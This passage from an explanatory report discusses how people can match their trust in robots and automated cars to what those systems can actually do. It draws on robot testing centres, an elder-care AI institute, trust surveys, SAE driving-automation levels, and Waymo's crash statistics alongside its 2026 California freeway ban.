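Yanco's NERVE Center does this kind of outside testing, though not specifically of self-assessment. Brennen reports that it tests robots for companies, universities and government in collaboration with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to dblp, Norton and Yanco co-wrote a 2022 handbook of methods for testing small drones underground and in cramped indoor spaces. A report of benchmark results followed in 2023. Published methods let others repeat a test and check a manufacturer's figures.

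The centre's 2026 expansion to Amherst will add tests for robots in farming, water, healthcare and infrastructure inspection, as well as tests for athletic shoes. UMass Amherst also plans portable equipment for testing in the field. Field testing matters if a robot's silence means different things on easy and hard courses, because laboratory results may then not hold in a muddy field. Norton included "robots, humans, and human-robot interaction" among the things the centre's tests should evaluate. The tests need to cover people as well as robots because matching trust to ability requires measuring both.

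### Trust when the user is an older adult

Some users cannot easily check a robot for themselves. AI-CARING, an institute that Yanco co-led with Sonia Chernova of Georgia Tech, develops AI and robotic systems to help older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, take their medicines on schedule, cook safely and stay at home. UMass Lowell (2021) announced the institute with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. Lowell's $2.4 million share covered research on building trust between people and robots and on evaluating the systems. The Lowell team included Paul Robinette, whose evacuation experiment had shown that people readily follow a robot that has already made mistakes.

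A person who doesn't remember whether they took a pill has nothing to check the system's answer against, unlike the slalom operators, who could compare the robot's choice with the label on the box. Practice helped the people memorising images match their trust to the system's ability, but it won't reliably help someone who may forget the system's earlier mistakes.

The institute's full name refers to "networked groups" because the systems are meant to work with caregivers as well. Two people therefore have to trust the same system appropriately, often with different information. If a daughter hears nothing from her father's medication system, he may have taken his pills, or the system may have missed that he didn't. An operator faces the same uncertainty when a system is silent, but the daughter is somewhere else and can't look. Understanding the system's limits may therefore be more important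 for the caregiver than for the person receiving care. This is an application of the idea of appropriate trust, not a finding of the institute.

### Robots' estimates of their own uncertainty in 2026

Yanco's 2018 statement is no longer entirely true. Robots can now gauge how well they will do at some tasks, and researchers have begun to build in ways to detect other kinds of uncertainty. *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory* (Zewe, November 2026) describes UQ-DAAAM, an MIT system that looks for mistakes in a robot's memory of what it has seen. The system compares descriptions of the same object from different viewpoints and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It then picks further views to reduce the uncertainty and combines the descriptions into a better one. In one case, the system first couldn't describe a dark object on a roof, then identified it as a squirrel, and finally as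 a chimney.

Luca Carlone of MIT said that letting a robot "know what it doesn't know" will be essential to using the technology safely. The method can fail when an object looks like the wrong thing from every side. A robot that mistook an object for a squirrel from all three viewpoints would presumably be confident in the wrong answer because the three views agreed.

Identifying an object also falls well short of proficiency as Norton and colleagues define it. Zewe imagines a person in an emergency asking a robot to fetch a defibrillator from down the hall. A robot with a better memory is less likely to have mislabeled the defibrillator as a fire extinguisher. But the person also needs to know whether the robot can get it off the wall and bring it back in time, or whether they should run and get it themselves.

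## Automated cars and the people around them

Few people have steered a robot through a slalom, but most adults have parked a car. Yanco's talk includes an online survey of attitudes to robot autonomy in which 176 people, nearly all of them with driving experience, considered six situations:

- parking your own car by hand
- having another driver park beside your car
- having a self-parking car pull in beside your car
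- letting your own car park itself, with no override
- letting your own car park itself, with an override
- leaving the parking to a taxi driver

Desai, Stubbs and colleagues (2009) reported the survey in a workshop paper, *Creating trustworthy robots*. They call the questionnaire preliminary and say its results illustrate some of the biases that robots may need to overcome before people trust them. "Biases" may be too strong a word. Someone wary of a self-parking car might be underrating it or might be right, and we can't tell which from a survey of attitudes without figures on how well such cars park.

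The two versions of the self-parking car differ only in the override, so comparing them tests how much people value it. People might want an override because they expect to catch the car's mistakes, or because they dislike having no say. Having some control may raise trust by itself. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues cite preliminary research suggesting that people may trust a robot more if they press the button that starts its task. This extra trust isn't justified, because pressing the button doesn't make the robot better at the task.

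An override can make parking safer only if the driver spots the mistake in time and is right to step in. As with the robot in the glare, a driver who steps in at the wrong moments could do worse than one who never steps in.

### What people say would make them trust a car

In *Identifying Factors that Influence Trust in Automated Cars and Medical Diagnosis Systems* (Carlson, Drury and colleagues, 2014), Yanco and four co-authors later asked which facts would affect people's trust in an automated car or a machine that diagnoses illness. They wrote eight versions of a survey, four about cars and four about diagnosis. The car was in either fast, heavy traffic or slow, light traffic, and its maker was either Google or a small startup. The medical machine diagnosed either cancer or a minor illness, and was either IBM's Watson or a startup's machine.

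The team recruited 100 people for each version through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. After removing anyone who failed simple attention checks, they had 355 responses about cars and 382 about diagnosis. People rated from 1 to 7 how much each factor would influence their trust. The table gives the mean ratings for some of the factors, with their ranks among the 28 factors for cars and the 29 for diagnosis.

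| Factor | Car | Diagnosis machine |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on past performance | 5.98 (1st) | 6.04 (3rd) |
| The person's own research | 5.82 (3rd) | 5.04 (22nd) |
| Indicators of errors or problems | 5.79 (4th) | 5.52 (13th) |
| Understanding how it works | 5.54 (9th) | 5.03 (23rd) |
| Seeing it fail | 5.37 (16th) | 5.15 (19th) |
| Ability to communicate effectively | 4.60 (26th) | 4.61 (26th) |
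| Appearance | 3.01 (28th) | 2.64 (29th) |

Carlson and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in rank, but the larger differences make sense. Patients expected a doctor to check the machine, and they rated the doctor's verification and training highly. Car users had nobody to check the car for them, so their own research and understanding mattered more.

The survey's examples of communication were accurate grammar and breadth of vocabulary, so the low rating for communication does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people want robots to explain their failures. Indicators of errors or problems, which are closer to the slalom robot's warnings, ranked fourth for cars.

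These ratings show what people believe would influence them, which may differ from what actually does. Someone can sincerely call crash statistics the most important factor and then get into a car because a friend likes it. "Seeing it fail" ranked only 16th, yet the slalom operators' trust fell when their robot became less reliable.

Brands also mattered in the survey. In the fast-traffic versions, people gave an average of 3.19 out of 7 to the statement that they trusted the car because Google had made it, and 2.41 to the matching statement about a small startup. Carlson and colleagues conclude that small companies will have to work harder to win users' trust. That is plausible, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even Google's name wasn't much of a reason to trust the car. The comparison is also a little unfair to the startup, since a person could think its car was excellent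 and still disagree that they trusted it *because* the company was small.

### Judging a car with no driver

In two of the parking situations, a person or an automated system is parking in the space next to the respondent's car, and the respondent can't override the maneuver. A pedestrian near an automated car has no override either, and risks injury rather than scratched paint.

People on foot often check a driver's face before they step into the road, and a driver can nod or wave them across. A robotaxi has no driver, and from the kerb, a car slowing because it has detected a pedestrian can look the same as one slowing to turn. Yanco's talk raises this problem with two slides on Zoox, a robotaxi company, one of which links to a City of Edmonton page on pedestrian safety.

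Morales and colleagues describe a study in which Rothenbücher and colleagues used a car with a costumed driver to examine how pedestrians deal with autonomous vehicles. Some participants showed clear signs of feeling at risk, which Morales and colleagues take as evidence that such vehicles need to communicate better with bystanders. The participants could also have been reacting sensibly to a car they knew nothing about.

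Yanco's next slide, headed "Bystander Feedback", cites a 2020 book chapter on how robots can communicate during failures, by Daniel Brooks, Yanco, Steinfeld and three others. Brooks had already worked on the problem for some years. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) adopt Brooks's definition of failure, "a degraded state of ability" that makes a system's behaviour depart from what is ideal, normal or correct. They apply it to perceived failures as well as actual ones, because people sometimes mistake intentional but unexpected behaviour for an error. For example, bystanders may think a robotaxi is broken when it stops in the middle of a street for a good reason.

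According to Morales and colleagues, Brooks found that people were better at helping a robot with a phone app than with lights and buttons on the robot. Icons and sounds also worked well for showing whether a robot was okay, needed help, was safe or dangerous, or had shut off.

An app may suit a passer-by who has time to help a stranded delivery robot, but it is little use to someone halfway across a road, who needs a signal they can see or hear at once. Unlike a single warning light, the icons also distinguish whether the robot is working from whether it is safe to be near. A robot that is working perfectly may be about to swing a heavy arm, while one that has shut down may be harmless.

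An icon on a car can also confuse people on the street because everyone nearby can see it, unlike a driver's wave, which is usually meant for one person. If the car has stopped for a woman at the crossing and displays "safe", a cyclist coming up on its other side may think the message is for him. Bystanders also have no chance to learn how often the signal is wrong, whereas someone operating a robot with imperfect warnings might eventually learn this.

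Honig and Oron-Gilad found 52 studies that looked at robot failures from the point of view of users or bystanders, but few dealt with how robots communicate failures. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) has since addressed the subject with a field study on city streets of how uncertain robots can ask bystanders for help.

Whether bystanders will help also depends on what they have just seen the robot do. Morales and colleagues had 64 people watch a Baxter robot pack groceries. It sometimes threw a foam potato past the person's shoulder, waved a cereal box close to them or pushed the bag off the table. At another point, it failed to pick up a box, and the person could help by putting the box in or under its gripper. About 81% helped if this failure came first, compared with 60% if they had already seen the damaging or threatening failures.

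The gap is about seven people, with 32 in each order, so its size is uncertain. Those who kept away from the robot may well have been showing appropriate trust, rather than lost trust that a designer should try to win back, because helping meant reaching into the workspace of a machine that had just behaved erratically.

### Cars that need a driver

In the other parking situations, a self-parking car with an override is like today's cars with driver assistance, and one without an override is like today's driverless taxis. This report applies the idea of appropriate trust to compare them, but Yanco has not published such an analysis.

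In *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), Walker, Forster and colleagues, who also aim for calibrated trust, distinguish cars by the levels defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the person is still legally and practically the driver and must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the person can stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis limited to certain areas, nobody in the car has to take over.

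Appropriate trust in a Level 2 car is therefore much like appropriate trust in the slalom robot, except that the driver has far less time to take over. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 29 metres a second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand what is happening will have gone nearly 90 metres before acting.

Supervising a car that rarely fails is also harder than it sounds. Carlson and colleagues point out that people who only monitor automation gradually lose their vigilance and their skill at doing the job by hand. A more reliable system can make this worse, because it gives the driver less practice and fewer reasons to pay attention.

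Experience with an automated system doesn't necessarily help drivers remember its limitations. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, but they tended to forget limitations they had read about and never encountered while driving.

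The drivers had settled on a level of trust based on only one route. Walker and colleagues suggest measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by time or distance. By that standard, someone who has driven 20,000 miles on clear motorways is still a beginner in snow.

A Level 3 car lets the driver stop watching the road, but the driver then depends on the car to detect situations it can't handle. If the car misses a problem, it won't alert the driver, who may be reading a book. A Level 2 driver who is paying attention has a chance of catching a failure that the car has missed.

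### Cars that only need a passenger

Walker and colleagues argue that over-trust is less of a concern in Level 4 vehicles, such as driverless taxis, because the rider can't improve the trip by watching the road. They see the main risk as people not using a system that would have served them well. They are right about the rider's behaviour during the trip, since dozing off makes no difference in a driverless taxi, though it is dangerous in a Level 2 car.

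But the rider still has to decide whether to get in, and can trust the taxi too much when deciding. A few uneventful rides are poor evidence of safety because crashes are rare. The rider has to rely on the whole fleet's record, which is also what respondents to Carlson and colleagues' survey said they cared about most.

Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service with the best-known safety record, has a strong case that its cars crash less than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

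A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't depend on Waymo's own analysis, also found that the cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Someone who refuses to ride in the cars on city streets because they think the cars crash more than people do is under-trusting them.

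The reductions behind this average vary widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The smaller reduction doesn't prove that the cars drive worse in San Francisco, since human drivers there may crash at a different rate. But for a San Franciscan who wants to know how much safer a robotaxi is than a human driver, 35% is a better figure than the average.

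### When a good average isn't enough

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

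It had done the same in May after similar incidents, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides starting in late July. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones anyway.

The crash figures are consistent with the ban. Waymo said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't add to a count of crashes. With luck, a fleet could drive into closures every week without crashing.

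Even if some of those incidents did end in crashes, the average might barely change. Suppose that one mile in every 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and that human drivers crash there at their usual rate of 4.06 per million miles. Suppose also that a robotaxi is 50 times as likely as a human to crash there, but has 1.28 crashes per million miles everywhere else. Its overall rate would be only about 1.30, still about 68% below the human rate. These assumptions are invented, but they show that a robotaxi can have a serious weakness that barely affects its average crash rate.

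A robotaxi passenger may realise that the car is making a mistake but has no way to steer it, whereas a Level 2 driver who sees traffic cones ahead can take the wheel. Construction workers are even worse off than the passenger because they never chose to rely on the car.

In effect, the regulator made a decision for passengers that they couldn't make themselves. It stopped the cars from driving on freeways but let them continue on city streets, where Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week. That is closer to appropriate trust than banning the cars everywhere or keeping them on freeways because of the 82% figure.

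Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that passengers expect these cars to work perfectly but shouldn't. He thinks companies should be more open about the cars' limitations, including how much they depend on remote staff who step in when a car has trouble. This would help passengers decide how much to trust the cars, though a passenger who knows that the cars struggle with construction zones still needs to know whether there is one on the route.

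Reimer also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven a year ago may be weak evidence of how today's cars drive. An update could fix the problem with closures, but it could also introduce a new problem that the old record doesn't cover.

California will keep the restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The useful figures are how many closures the cars meet and how many they enter, since more miles on ordinary streets won't show whether they can handle these hazards. If the updated cars passed 300 different closures without entering any, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Three cars made the same mistake in Burlingame on the same day, and because the cars share software, others may repeat a mistake that one makes.
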